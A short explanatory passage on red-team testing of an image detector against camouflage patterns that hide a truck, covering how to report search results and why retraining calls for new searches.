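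The service could then report, for example, that a team with full knowledge of the model searched for six weeks, and that its best pattern hid the truck on 12 of 60 flights. No confidence level applies to the search itself, because the team did not draw its patterns at random. A better team might find a pattern that hides the truck more often, just as attackers who knew about a patch finder got past defences that had stopped simpler attacks. The report is still far more useful than a low average, because a commander can see from it how much effort it took to beat the detector.

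All of this holds for only one version of the model. Once the developers have retrained it on the red team's best pattern, the detector will probably find trucks with that pattern, and flying over the same truck again would mostly test whether it had learned that one pattern. The testers need patterns that the developers have not seen, so the red team has to search again from the start. The test still has to include the green truck too, because the National Academies' committee found that ordinary performance often drops as a model becomes more robust.
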